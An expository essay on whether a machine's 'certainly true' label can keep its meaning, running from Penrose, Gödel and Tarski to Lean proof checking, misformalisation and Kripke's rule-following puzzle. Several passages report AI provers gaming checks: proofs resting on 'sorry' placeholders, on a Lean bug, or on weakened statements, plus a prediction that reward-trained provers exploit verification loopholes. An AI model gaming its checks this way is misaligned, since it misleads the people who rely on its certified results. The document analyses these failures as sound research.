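# Whether a machine's label for certain truth can keep its intended meaning

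## The label and the ideas needed to discuss it

A truth-label is any symbol that a system attaches to some of its statements and that its designers intend to mean "certainly true". One example is a tick that a theorem-proving program prints beside its finished results. Designers may not be able to choose what the symbol means, because the program that applies it responds to inputs and internal states, not to truth as such. The difficulty grows when the machine can reason about its own symbol, learn the program it runs, extend that program or build another machine. Most exact results on the subject come from mathematical logic, where logicians have studied since the 1930s what a system of rules can establish about its own reliability.

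### Penrose's robots and their ☆

The physicist Roger Penrose gave the question its sharpest form in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He imagined robots that learn mathematics, without anyone programming it into them line by line, until they do it at least as well as people. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) listed the kinds of method he had in mind: artificial neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs, natural selection among the robots, and simulated surroundings for them to develop in. The finished robot may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but people can inspect the methods that produced it.

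Penrose supposes that the robots make mistakes, as human mathematicians do, but can correct them by their own standards. The robots mark a more secure class of assertions with a star, ☆. The computer scientist McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, quotes a passage from the book in which these assertions "are to be unassailable, according to the robot's own criteria". The robots may think about anything, including uncountable infinities, but in the book's central argument they put the ☆ only on statements that a particular computation never ends.

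Penrose needed the symbol because he wanted to show that no computation could match human mathematical understanding. The theorem he relied on concerns procedures whose verdicts are never wrong, but mathematicians are sometimes wrong. McDermott's example is Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 published a proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map). The proof was accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a paper in 1890 showing that it was flawed. Penrose answered that the error was correctable, and that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that Appel and Haken found in 1976.

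The ☆ builds that answer into the robots. It separates slips, which a robot would withdraw on a second look, from conclusions the robot regards as settled, so the theorem applies only to the settled ones. Penrose allowed that a robot might occasionally attach a ☆ to a falsehood, at least partly through chance events in its workings or surroundings, and he spent several sections of the book on ways to filter out such cases.

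### Three things the symbol could mean

So far "unassailable" has done duty for at least three different ideas, which need separate names.

- On the **intended meaning**, the label marks only statements that are true.
- On the **procedural meaning**, it marks whatever a given program or set of rules leads the system to mark.
- On the **confidence meaning**, it marks whatever the system holds beyond doubt by its own criteria.

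Penrose defines the ☆ in terms of the robot's own criteria, so his wording matches the confidence meaning, but his argument requires more than confidence. In his 1996 reply he measures mathematical errors against an "impersonal (ideal) standard", which belongs to the intended meaning, and he holds that human mathematicians, given time, can normally tell whether they have met it. McDermott doubted that anything could be both as informal as a feeling of certainty and as accurate as Penrose required.

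The procedural meaning is the easiest to secure, but it guarantees little else, as a toy program of McDermott's shows. Given any sentence P, the program prints "P and not-P". The program's rules are consistent, since they never put the computer in two states at once, but the printed sentences, read as claims about the world, contradict themselves. If the program also printed a ☆ in front of each sentence, the ☆ would have an exact procedural meaning, and anyone with the program listing could predict where it would appear, but every sentence it marked would be false.

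The three meanings agree on easy statements, such as "every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes". A robot can check the 49 cases one by one. The statement is true, so if the robot's program attaches the ☆ to statements checked this way, and the robot has no doubt about the result, the statement qualifies for the ☆ under all three meanings.

Now suppose the search has no upper limit. A program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture amounts to the claim that this program never halts. Suppose a robot constructs a long argument for the claim, the argument passes every check the robot knows, and the robot has no doubt left. The ☆ then belongs there on the confidence meaning. But if the argument has a gap that none of those checks can detect, and some enormous even number would in fact make the program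 halt, the ☆ does not belong there on the intended meaning. On the procedural meaning, neither the robot's certainty nor the facts about even numbers matter. If the routine that prints the ☆ requires ten checks and the robot has run nine, the statement does not qualify yet. If a fault makes the routine print a ☆ after every sentence that ends in "never halts", the statement qualifies.

The intended meaning of ☆ does not require the machine to mark every truth, so a machine that marked nothing would satisfy it, though it would be useless. It also does not require the machine to have good reasons for its marks. A ☆ placed on the four-colour theorem in 1885 because of Kempe's flawed proof would have fit the intended meaning, since the theorem is true, but a ☆ on "Kempe's proof is valid" would not have.

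Philosophers of mathematics use a similar threefold division. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) uses F for the statements that a given set of formal rules proves, T for the statements that are true, and K for those that are "absolutely provable", meaning provable by any means open to an idealised mathematician. F corresponds to the procedural meaning, and T supplies the standard for the intended one. K looks like the confidence meaning, but Koellner assumes from the outset that everything in K is true, and we can't assume that about everything a particular machine is sure of.

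### Formal systems, consistency and soundness

The claim that the even-number search never halts is an example of what Penrose calls a P-sentence, a statement that a specified computation never halts. Logicians call it a Π1 sentence and usually write it in the form "every whole number passes a certain test", where a computer can carry out the test on any single number. Running the computation for long enough will refute a false P-sentence, but no amount of running will show that a P-sentence is true, because the computation might always halt at the next step. Establishing that a P-sentence is true therefore takes an argument.

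A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose consequences a computer can list. The standard one for the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms include simple facts about addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. For every formal system there is a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) that produces exactly the statements the system proves.

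A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that in ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets a system prove every statement in its language. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q. A computer program, however, can contradict itself without asserting every statement. McDermott remarks that one could alter his contradictory program to give sensible answers about whether the earth is flat while it still contradicted itself about everything else.

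A system is sound for a class of statements if every statement it proves in that class is true. The logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, complained that *Shadows of the Mind* switched between soundness for P-sentences and soundness for all statements of arithmetic. Penrose accepted the criticism and replied that soundness for P-sentences, the weaker condition, was enough for his Gödelian arguments.

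The weaker sense is also much easier to handle. A formal system that contains PA is consistent if and only if it is sound for P-sentences, an observation Feferman credits to David Hilbert. Suppose such a system proves that some computation never halts, but the computation halts after a million steps. PA can verify those steps, so the system also proves that the computation halts and is therefore inconsistent. A consistent system thus never proves a false P-sentence. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including false P-sentences.

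### A truth that a sound procedure misses

Penrose built on an argument from Alan Turing's 1930s work on computations that never halt, and McDermott restates that argument in a few lines. All programs that take a whole number as input are numbered, and C(q, n) is the run of program q on input n. A is a procedure for certifying that runs never stop. Given the pair (q, n), A stops only when it has concluded that C(q, n) never stops; otherwise A runs for ever. A is sound if C(q, n) never stops whenever A stops on (q, n).

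1. Give A the same number twice. The run A(n, n) depends on the single number n, so some program on the numbered list carries out exactly this run. Let k be that program's number. Then C(k, n) and A(n, n) are the same run, whatever n is.
2. Let n be k itself. C(k, k) is the same run as A(k, k), which means that the computation under examination is the examination.
3. Suppose that this run stops. By stopping, A has certified that C(k, k) never stops, and because A is sound, C(k, k) never stops. But C(k, k) is the run that has just stopped, which is a contradiction.
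4. So the run never stops. "C(k, k) never stops" is a true P-sentence, and A, whose only signal is to stop, never signals it.

Feferman summarizes the argument as "soundness of A implies incompleteness of A". Anyone who follows the four steps and trusts A to be sound can see that C(k, k) never stops, although A cannot certify this. This trust is necessary because step 3 fails if A is unsound, and A may well then stop on (k, k) and so certify a falsehood. An outsider who is unsure whether A is sound cannot justifiably assert the missing sentence either. McDermott found the argument convincing but "a bit anticlimactic", because he thought nobody in his right mind takes human mathematicians to embody a sound algorithm.

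Adding the missing sentence to A produces a different program, with its own number k and its own missing sentence.

Kurt Gödel had proved the corresponding result for formal systems in 1931. For any consistent formal system F that contains PA, he constructed a P-sentence G(F), now called the Gödel sentence of F, which PA proves equivalent to the statement "F does not prove G(F)". If F did prove G(F), it would prove a false P-sentence, which a consistent system containing PA cannot do. So F does not prove G(F), which means G(F) is true. His second theorem is that no consistent formal system containing PA can prove its own consistency.

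The intended meaning of a truth-label allows a machine to leave truths unmarked, so none of this yet counts against it. The second theorem does show, however, that a label can be untruthful even if the statements that carry it never conflict. The following counterexample draws on Feferman. PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent produces no contradiction. A machine that put a ☆ on everything the enlarged system proves would never mark both a statement and its negation, and every P-sentence it marked would be true. But it would also mark the false claim that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds.

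Such a machine could follow its program exactly and register no doubt about any of it. Which of the three meanings does a symbol inside a machine have, and what could make that meaning the intended one?

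## Fixing the meaning by an explicit definition

The most direct way to give a symbol its intended meaning is to define it. Designers would write a formula that holds for all true statements and no others, build it into the machine, and have the machine mark a statement with ☆ only when it satisfies the formula. No such formula exists in the language of arithmetic for arithmetic as a whole. One does exist for P-sentences, but no program can mark exactly the sentences that satisfy it.

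### Tarski's theorem

A definition of truth has to be about sentences, but arithmetic is about numbers. Gödel solved this problem by giving every formula a code number, so that a formula with a free variable, Ψ(x), can describe a sentence by describing its code. For any such Ψ, there is a sentence θ that PA proves equivalent to "Ψ holds of the code of θ". This is the diagonal lemma. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (Assadi and Salehi, 2020) gives a short proof, which runs roughly as follows.

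1. Take any formula with a gap, and let m be its code. Putting the number m into the gap produces a sentence. Let d(m) be that sentence's code. A computer can calculate d, and arithmetic can describe the calculation.
2. Let α(x) be the formula "Ψ holds of d(x)", and let a be its code.
3. Let θ be the sentence α(a), which comes from putting α's own code into α's gap. It amounts to "Ψ holds of d(a)".
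4. By the definition of d, d(a) is the code of α(a), which is θ. So θ is equivalent to "Ψ holds of the code of θ".

Alfred Tarski's theorem, that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences, follows from the lemma. Suppose that T(x) is such a formula, and let Ψ(x) be "not T(x)". The lemma gives a sentence λ that is true exactly when T does not hold of λ's code. If λ is true, T holds of its code, so λ is false. If λ is false, T does not hold of its code, so λ is true. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such formula T.

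The proof holds however long or complicated T is, and it does not depend on computing power, so a faster or larger machine would not help. Designers can define arithmetical truth in a stronger language, such as set theory's. But a machine that reasons in the stronger language has more sentences to label, and by the same argument that language cannot define truth for all of them. Designers could also add T as a new symbol with axioms instead of a definition, but there are limits on which axioms T can obey.

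Penrose cited Tarski's theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* to support the claim that no formal system can properly capture soundness or truth. Feferman pointed out that this holds for soundness over all arithmetical sentences. But the theorem does not prevent a formal system from capturing soundness for the P-sentences, which carry the ☆ in Penrose's central argument.

### Truth for P-sentences

Feferman's review contains the necessary formula. Let H(q, n, y) mean that the number y codes a record of the run C(q, n) from its start to the step at which it halts. A computer can check any proposed record, and the check can be written as a formula of arithmetic. The sentence "No y satisfies H(q, n, y)" is then true exactly when C(q, n) never halts. So designers can define "x is a true P-sentence" as "x codes a sentence of the form 'C(q, n) never halts', and no y satisfies H(q, n, y)".

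Tarski's contradiction does not arise here. The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not a true P-sentence". But denying that a computation runs for ever means claiming that it halts, so λ can be written as "a certain computation halts", which is not a P-sentence. Therefore λ is not a true P-sentence, and so λ is true.

Logicians have similar definitions for larger classes of sentences, grouped by the number of switches between "every" and "some". "Every program on this list halts on some input", for example, switches once. For any fixed limit on the number of switches, a formula of arithmetic can define truth for the sentences within that limit, but no single formula works for every limit. Tarski's argument does not rule out these partial definitions because the negation of each one falls outside the class it covers.

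Designers can define in arithmetic exactly what the ☆ should mean on a P-sentence, but no program can put it on all the true P-sentences and no others. If a program could list exactly the true P-sentences, a certifying procedure could wait until "C(q, n) never halts" appeared on the list and then stop. That procedure would be sound and would never miss a case, which contradicts Turing's argument that every sound procedure misses one.

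Three properties of a set of statements are easy to confuse. The set is **definable** if some arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of its members. It is **listable** if some program prints every member and nothing else. It is **decidable** if some program, given any statement, correctly determines whether that statement is in the set.

| Set | Definable | Listable | Decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
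| Correct proofs in PA | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentences that PA proves | yes | yes | no |
| True sentences of the form "this computation halts" | yes | yes | no |
| True P-sentences | yes | no | no |
| True sentences of arithmetic | no | no | no |

### Derivability as a substitute

Designers who can't build a truth detector usually pick a formal system F that they trust and define the label as "derivable in F". The machine can check any proposed proof mechanically, and if F is sound, the label keeps its intended meaning. In arithmetic, the definition is "some y codes a proof in F of the sentence with code x".

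One might expect the set of marked sentences to settle what such a label means. Feferman showed in 1960 that it does not.

PA cannot prove its own consistency, the statement that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Writing out that statement requires a formula that picks out the axioms of PA. There are infinitely many, since induction gives one for every property that arithmetic can express. The obvious formula, Ax(x), checks whether the formula with code x has the shape of an axiom. Feferman used a different one, here called Ax\*(x): "x codes an axiom of PA, and the axioms of PA with codes up to x are jointly consistent".

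1. Ax\* picks out exactly the right axioms. If PA is consistent, so is every part of it, and the extra condition never excludes anything. PA can even confirm this for each particular axiom, because PA proves the consistency of every finite batch of its own axioms.
2. Now suppose that a contradiction followed from the axioms that satisfy Ax\*. Its derivation would use only finitely many of them. Let m be the largest of their codes. Since m satisfies Ax\*, the axioms with codes up to m are jointly consistent. But every axiom in the derivation is among those, so they are not jointly consistent. Hence no contradiction follows.
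3. The reasoning in step 2 is elementary enough for PA to carry out. So PA proves the consistency statement built from Ax\*.

Gödel's second theorem still holds because PA cannot prove that Ax and Ax\* define the same axioms. PA can prove that they agree on any one axiom, but if it could prove that they agree on all of them at once, it could derive the ordinary consistency statement from the easy one. The construction also depends on a condition that no program can test outright, since "these axioms are jointly consistent" is itself a P-sentence. Feferman proved that when the formula for the axioms merely describes how a program lists them, a consistent system containing PA cannot prove the resulting consistency statement.

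Suppose a machine that reasons in PA has two labels, a white star for "derivable from the Ax axioms" and a black star for "derivable from the Ax\* axioms". If PA is consistent, the two stars will always appear on the same sentences. But the machine can prove that the black star never appears on "0 = 1", and it cannot prove this of the white star. What a machine can prove about its label therefore depends on the definition it reasons from as well as on the sentences the label marks.

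The machine's proof about the black star would also be poor evidence that its axioms are safe, because Step 2 doesn't rely on any special property of PA. If the same construction were applied to an inconsistent list of axioms, the revised definition would stop counting axioms where the list became inconsistent, and PA would prove that the counted axioms are consistent. A designer who received this proof would learn nothing about the original list.

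J. Barkley Rosser devised a simpler example in the 1930s. On his definition, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. Assadi and Salehi show that in a consistent system, exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. But PA proves that "0 ≠ 0" is not provable in Rosser's sense. PA has a proof of "0 = 0" and can check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of "0 ≠ 0", and the definition disqualifies any proof with a larger code. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports Kurahashi's result that, for one Rosser-style definition, a system proves one formulation of its own consistency but not another.

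Logicians call this dependence on wording intensionality, and the survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) treats it as a basic limit on how far the second theorem applies. Logicians still dispute which formula should be called "consistent" in the ordinary sense. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the standard formula is not equivalent, within PA, to what Hilbert meant by consistency, and that PA can formalise a proof of Hilbert's version. The paper accepts Gödel's mathematics but disputes the translation between the formula and the idea, which a proof in PA can't settle by itself.

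### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, mathematicians already use a truth-label that means "derivable in F". People or AI systems write out a statement and its proof in full formal detail, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Most users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement can be derived from the stated axioms by Lean's rules, given the definitions the statement depends on. Lean's three standard axioms are a principle that treats equivalent propositions as equal, a principle about forming quotients (treating related objects as one), and the axiom of choice. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this does not certify that the formal statement matches the problem someone had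 in mind, or that the original problem was correct.

Even this narrow certificate takes some care to obtain. A Lean file can compile with part of a proof missing, because the placeholder "sorry" makes Lean assume the missing part. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one pairing of a model with a benchmark, for relying on that placeholder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a subtler failure. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a search command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had claimed for it depended on this bug.

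Lean's developers therefore maintain a stricter judge, Comparator, for proofs from sources that might cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to grade AI systems on open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, and they list what a submission must satisfy:

- The theorem it proves must be identical to a trusted copy of the statement.
- Every definition the statement depends on must also be identical, so that nobody can redefine a term to make the theorem trivial.
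- The proof may use only the three standard axioms. "Sorry" fails this test, and so does a shortcut that trusts Lean's compiler in place of the kernel.
- The whole proof must pass through a fresh run of the kernel, whatever the submitter's own copy of Lean reported.

The remaining things to trust are the kernel, Comparator itself and the isolated environment it runs in. A ☆ assigned according to Comparator's verdict would have about as clear a procedural meaning as anyone knows how to give it. It could still end up on a false claim if the checking software had an error or the formal statement differed from the intended one.

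### Errors in the kernel

When a bug lets a proof checker's kernel accept an invalid proof, users call it a soundness bug. Such bugs are rare, but Lean had two in one week of July 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it to prove "False", and from that any theorem. The exploit worked only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe.

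The other bug did affect Comparator, according to the release note for its 28 July fix (Lean, 2026). Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, describes the history in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and free of placeholders. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of "False", and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

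Lean's kernel had failed to check certain arguments in a complicated kind of definition. De Moura classed this as an error in the program, not in the theory behind it. So for a while, "accepted by Lean's kernel" and "derivable by Lean's rules" were different properties. Designers who define a label by a procedure need to choose whether the label refers to a particular program or to the rules the program is supposed to follow, because a bug can make them differ.

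An obvious remedy is to check each proof with a second, independently written kernel, and Lean's *Comparator* offers this as an option, using a checker called nanoda. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected was written so that the old nanoda would accept it. Someone had already reported and fixed the nanoda bug, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the file. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a third checker, which had earlier led to the discovery of a different soundness bug. That checker was only partly independent, and it shared the July error because its author had ported that part from the official kernel.

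The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another long-established proof assistant, and in many others. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger either of the July bugs by accident, since both required someone to bypass Lean's normal front end or attack the kernel's process. AI provers make the risk more serious, because developers often train them by rewarding accepted proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

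### Formal statements that miss the intended meaning

Wrong formal statements are far more common than kernel bugs, though kernel bugs get more attention. Subtraction is a simple source of them. When Lean subtracts whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it cannot return a negative result, so it sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. It also sets 2/0 equal to 0. A mathematician who writes "n − 1 is always less than n" means something true, but the statement is false for Lean's whole numbers, because 0 − 1 is 0.

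*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formal statements maintained by Google DeepMind, calls a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one a misformalisation. It attributes these failures to a wrong translation of a clear original, an original that leaves out details specialists take for granted, or a source that does not state what its author intended. Of 291 errors that contributors had fixed, 83% were faults of translation, with 48% misrepresenting the original and 35% being semantic slips. Formalising has sometimes improved the source as well. Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

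Measured rates depend heavily on what people count:

- Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report that by 2 October 2026 the Formal Conjectures repository held 3,604 formalised statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about 14 fixes for every 100 statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.
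- Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. They got 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. The same problems recur across variants, and one benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398, so dividing these numbers would not give an error rate.
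- Browning and colleagues also wrote their own set of 50 statements by hand, each the main result of a recent paper in a leading journal. They took ten months over it and reviewed every statement in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the audit exposed mistakes in the formalisations of 11 papers. For another 7, it found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false.

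The 50 hand-written statements give the most informative figure. The team included experienced Lean users and mostly chose the easier papers, yet 22% of the statements still had errors after its own review. The team fixed them all before release and knows of none since. But this was a single small sample, and most statements in circulation have had no comparable audit, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

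AI review can also miss false statements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalised part of statistical learning theory, an AI agent repeatedly reviewed its own work without recognising that three target statements were false. It kept restructuring the proofs, and a human found the errors by constructing counterexamples. Browning and colleagues had models audit statements written by people instead of their own work. That may explain some of the difference, but the samples are too small to say.

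These errors can make a problem impossible or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that no prover could have proved. Two AI provers then proved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Errors that make a problem too easy by weakening the statement are more dangerous for a truth-label, because the label ends up on a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Erdős problem 124 shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards what a proof has settled. In 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to prove a formal version of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the system exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* says that the formal statement contained an unintended extra assumption, which Aristotle's proof did not need. Both accounts could be right if the published question was already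 weaker than the original, but Lean's acceptance of the proof does not show whether it was.

### Checking large batches of machine-written proofs

By 2026 AI systems were producing so many formal proofs that nobody could referee each one in the traditional way. Mathematicians have responded by having software check the proofs while people concentrate on the statements, which are much shorter.

The largest batch described here comes from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue in which contributors also record conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues had an AI agent translate 492 of these conjectures into Lean, and their proof system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled 44. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that a human reviewed all 44 and found no misformalisation. Adamczewski then ran general-purpose language models on the same 492 conjectures, and Claude Opus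 4.8 proved or disproved 147, as judged by a checker called SafeVerify.

Adamczewski ran the model's submissions through Comparator as a cross-check. Comparator rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources, which brought the total to 144. Adamczewski did not review the statements again. He thinks it likely that some are wrong, and that wrong ones are easier to settle. If so, wrong statements make up a larger share of the 144 solved conjectures than of the full set, and the clean review of the earlier 44 only partly reassures us about the other hundred or so.

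Adamczewski and Bloom put more human effort into a smaller set of 68 conjectures. They took 50 of the formal statements from the Formal Conjectures collection and generated the other 18 by machine. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, checked each of the 18 against the original problem. Where the collection had several versions of a problem, he chose the most representative. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 within the benchmark's budget, and five in total with more attempts and money.

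Another safeguard is to fix the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can tailor it to the argument. *Formal Conjectures* reports three prominent cases from 2026 in which its collection of statements served this purpose. Mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem on the six-dimensional sphere, and formal proofs of the collection's existing statements confirmed both. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an external force also used the collection's statement, with only superficial changes. The statements could still have been wrong, but other people had written and reviewed them without knowing what the proofs would look like.

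The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on open conjectures. When it finds a proof or disproof, a person inspects the result, and most of these results show that the conjecture was misformalised. The maintainers also attach simple test theorems to new definitions, such as special cases with known answers, because disproving one shows that the definition is faulty.

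None of this requires anyone to understand the proof. Bloom wrote informal accounts of the five solutions that GPT-6 Astra found, and he and Adamczewski call these accounts placeholders. They write that the formal check makes them confident the proofs are correct, but that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them. For one of the five, Erdős problem 74, the formal theorem states only that a slowly growing function with a certain property exists, but the proof appears to give a specific one. Someone had to read the proof to notice that it seems to establish more than the statement Lean verified.

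## Fixing the meaning by training

Penrose's robots learn to use ☆ while they learn mathematics, without being given a definition of it. Their designers need to understand the training methods but not the resulting program. Penrose thought it fair to assume that they understand the methods, since there would be no point in doing AI if its procedures were unknowable.

He supposed that such robots were possible only to refute the idea, so he could leave supporters of AI to explain how training would give ☆ its intended meaning. They would have to say what the robots learn from, and why that would lead them to truth rather than to something that usually goes with it.

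### Where the corrections come from

Neural networks, genetic algorithms and natural selection all change a program and keep the changes that score better, so something has to supply the score. When a robot puts a ☆ on a P-sentence, a correction could come from several places:

- A human teacher reads the robot's argument and approves or rejects it.
- A proof checker tests a formal version of the argument.
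- Someone runs the computation for a while. If it halts, the ☆ was wrong.
- The robots live with the consequences in a simulated world, and those whose mathematics serves them better leave more copies.

Teachers would probably do much of the training. A proof checker only compares an argument with rules that someone has already chosen, and in a simulated world a false belief about whole numbers may do a robot no harm until it runs into an exception. McDermott, criticising another part of Penrose's argument, pointed out that people may need colleagues to get far in mathematics, and may take it up because of a "beloved third-grade math teacher". The simulated surroundings would then have to contain such people too.

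Running a computation directly tests the statement that it never halts, but can only refute that statement, not confirm it. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A program that searches for a counterexample halts when it reaches 906,150,257. A trainer who stopped the search at 900 million would have had no reason to correct a robot that put a ☆ on "this search never halts".

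### Why examples leave the rule open

Much simpler rules raise the same difficulty. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. This person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they had always meant a different function, "quus". The result of x quus y is x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every earlier answer the person gave fits both functions. The sceptic argues that if they want to go on using the word as before, they should therefore answer 5.

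The suggestion is logically possible, though Kripke called it "absolutely wild". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour. Better evidence therefore would not solve the puzzle, which is what fact could make it true that they meant plus. Remembering an instruction such as "count out both heaps, then count them together" would not help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

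The rival rules for ☆ are natural ones. Suppose a robot's training record contains 10,000 P-sentences, and the teachers judged every one correctly. Suppose also that a sound formal system F proves all the true ones, and a short run refutes each false one. Four rules then fit the record: mark what is true, mark what F proves, mark what the teachers would accept, and mark whatever has not halted within the longest run anyone has tried. These rules give different results for sentences outside the record.

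| Rule | The Gödel sentence G(F), for teachers who trust F | A false P-sentence with a subtly flawed proof and a very distant exception | A true P-sentence whose only proof, in F, is too long for the teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | mark | leave | mark |
| Provable in F | leave | leave | mark |
| Accepted by the teachers | mark | mark | leave |
| Not halted so far | mark | mark | mark |

A robot that learned "provable in F" would still keep to the intended meaning, which only rules out marking falsehoods. But the record does not single out F either. If an inconsistent system's shortest contradiction is longer than any proof in the training data, its short proofs could agree with F's in all 10,000 cases.

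Unlike Kripke's adder, a machine has a program and hardware that determine what it will do with the next sentence (leaving aside any random inputs), and someone could find out by running it. This fixes the procedural meaning of its ☆, but it doesn't settle whether a ☆ on a false sentence is a mistake or a correct application of one of the other rules.

### Dispositions

The most discussed reply to Kripke identifies what people mean by "+" with the answers they are disposed to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems with this reply. First, people have no disposition to add numbers so large that they would die before grasping them, so dispositions can't exclude a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people may be disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry and gives 28 for 19 + 19, the theory implies that 28 is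 the right answer for what she means by "+". Third, the theory needs to explain what she should answer, but a disposition only determines what she will answer.

In reply to the first problem, Simon Blackburn argued that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be struck there without any change in its nature, but a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A person with such a brain would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but that doesn't mean they have the potential to win the title now.

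Machines seem to do better here. Giving an adding machine more memory doesn't change its program, and the program determines what the larger machine would answer. With unlimited memory, its answers could match addition in every case.

This doesn't carry over to ☆. No program can list exactly the true P-sentences, so a machine that works from its program alone and never withdraws a mark cannot mark exactly those sentences, however much memory it has. Given unlimited time, it would mark some other set, which its own program lists. So if dispositions fix the meaning of ☆, they fix the procedural meaning. The theory also makes every ☆ that a faulty program prints correct, as it did with Smith's 28.

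To call some of the marks malfunctions, we need a standard independent of the machine's behaviour. Kripke made this point about the suggestion that an adder embodies an adding machine. Real machines break down, he argued, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. When Lean's kernel accepted a proof of "False" in July 2026, its developers could compare the code with rules they had written down. Nobody has written such rules for a program produced by training. Its designers have only the training record and what they hoped the robot would learn from it.

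### Simplicity

Kripke didn't accept that the sceptic can be answered by pointing out that "plus" is much simpler than "quus", though this is why nobody would guess "quus" from a few sums. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what fact these two hypotheses are about.

In machine learning, simplicity also helps to cause the result, whether or not it counts as evidence, because training methods can reach simple programs more easily than others. This bias could make it very unlikely that a robot learns a quus-like rule that breaks at some arbitrary number, which matters a good deal in practice.

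The bias toward simple programs is less help in choosing between truth and the teachers' approval. No program applies "true" itself, so the choice is between programs that look for sound arguments and programs that predict what teachers will accept. No general argument settles which kind is simpler. Programs that predict teachers might be simpler if teachers have regular habits and hard mathematics requires a complicated program, but more complicated if imitating people means imitating all their quirks.

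### Correction by a community

Kripke, in the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact about the individual. We say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially simple ones, and when his wrong answers look like slips rather than bizarre answers such as 5 for 68 + 57. This practice is useful because it lets a customer who wants five apples tell an ordinary grocer from one who calculates with quus. On this account, Smith's answer of 28 is a mistake because the people around her get 38.

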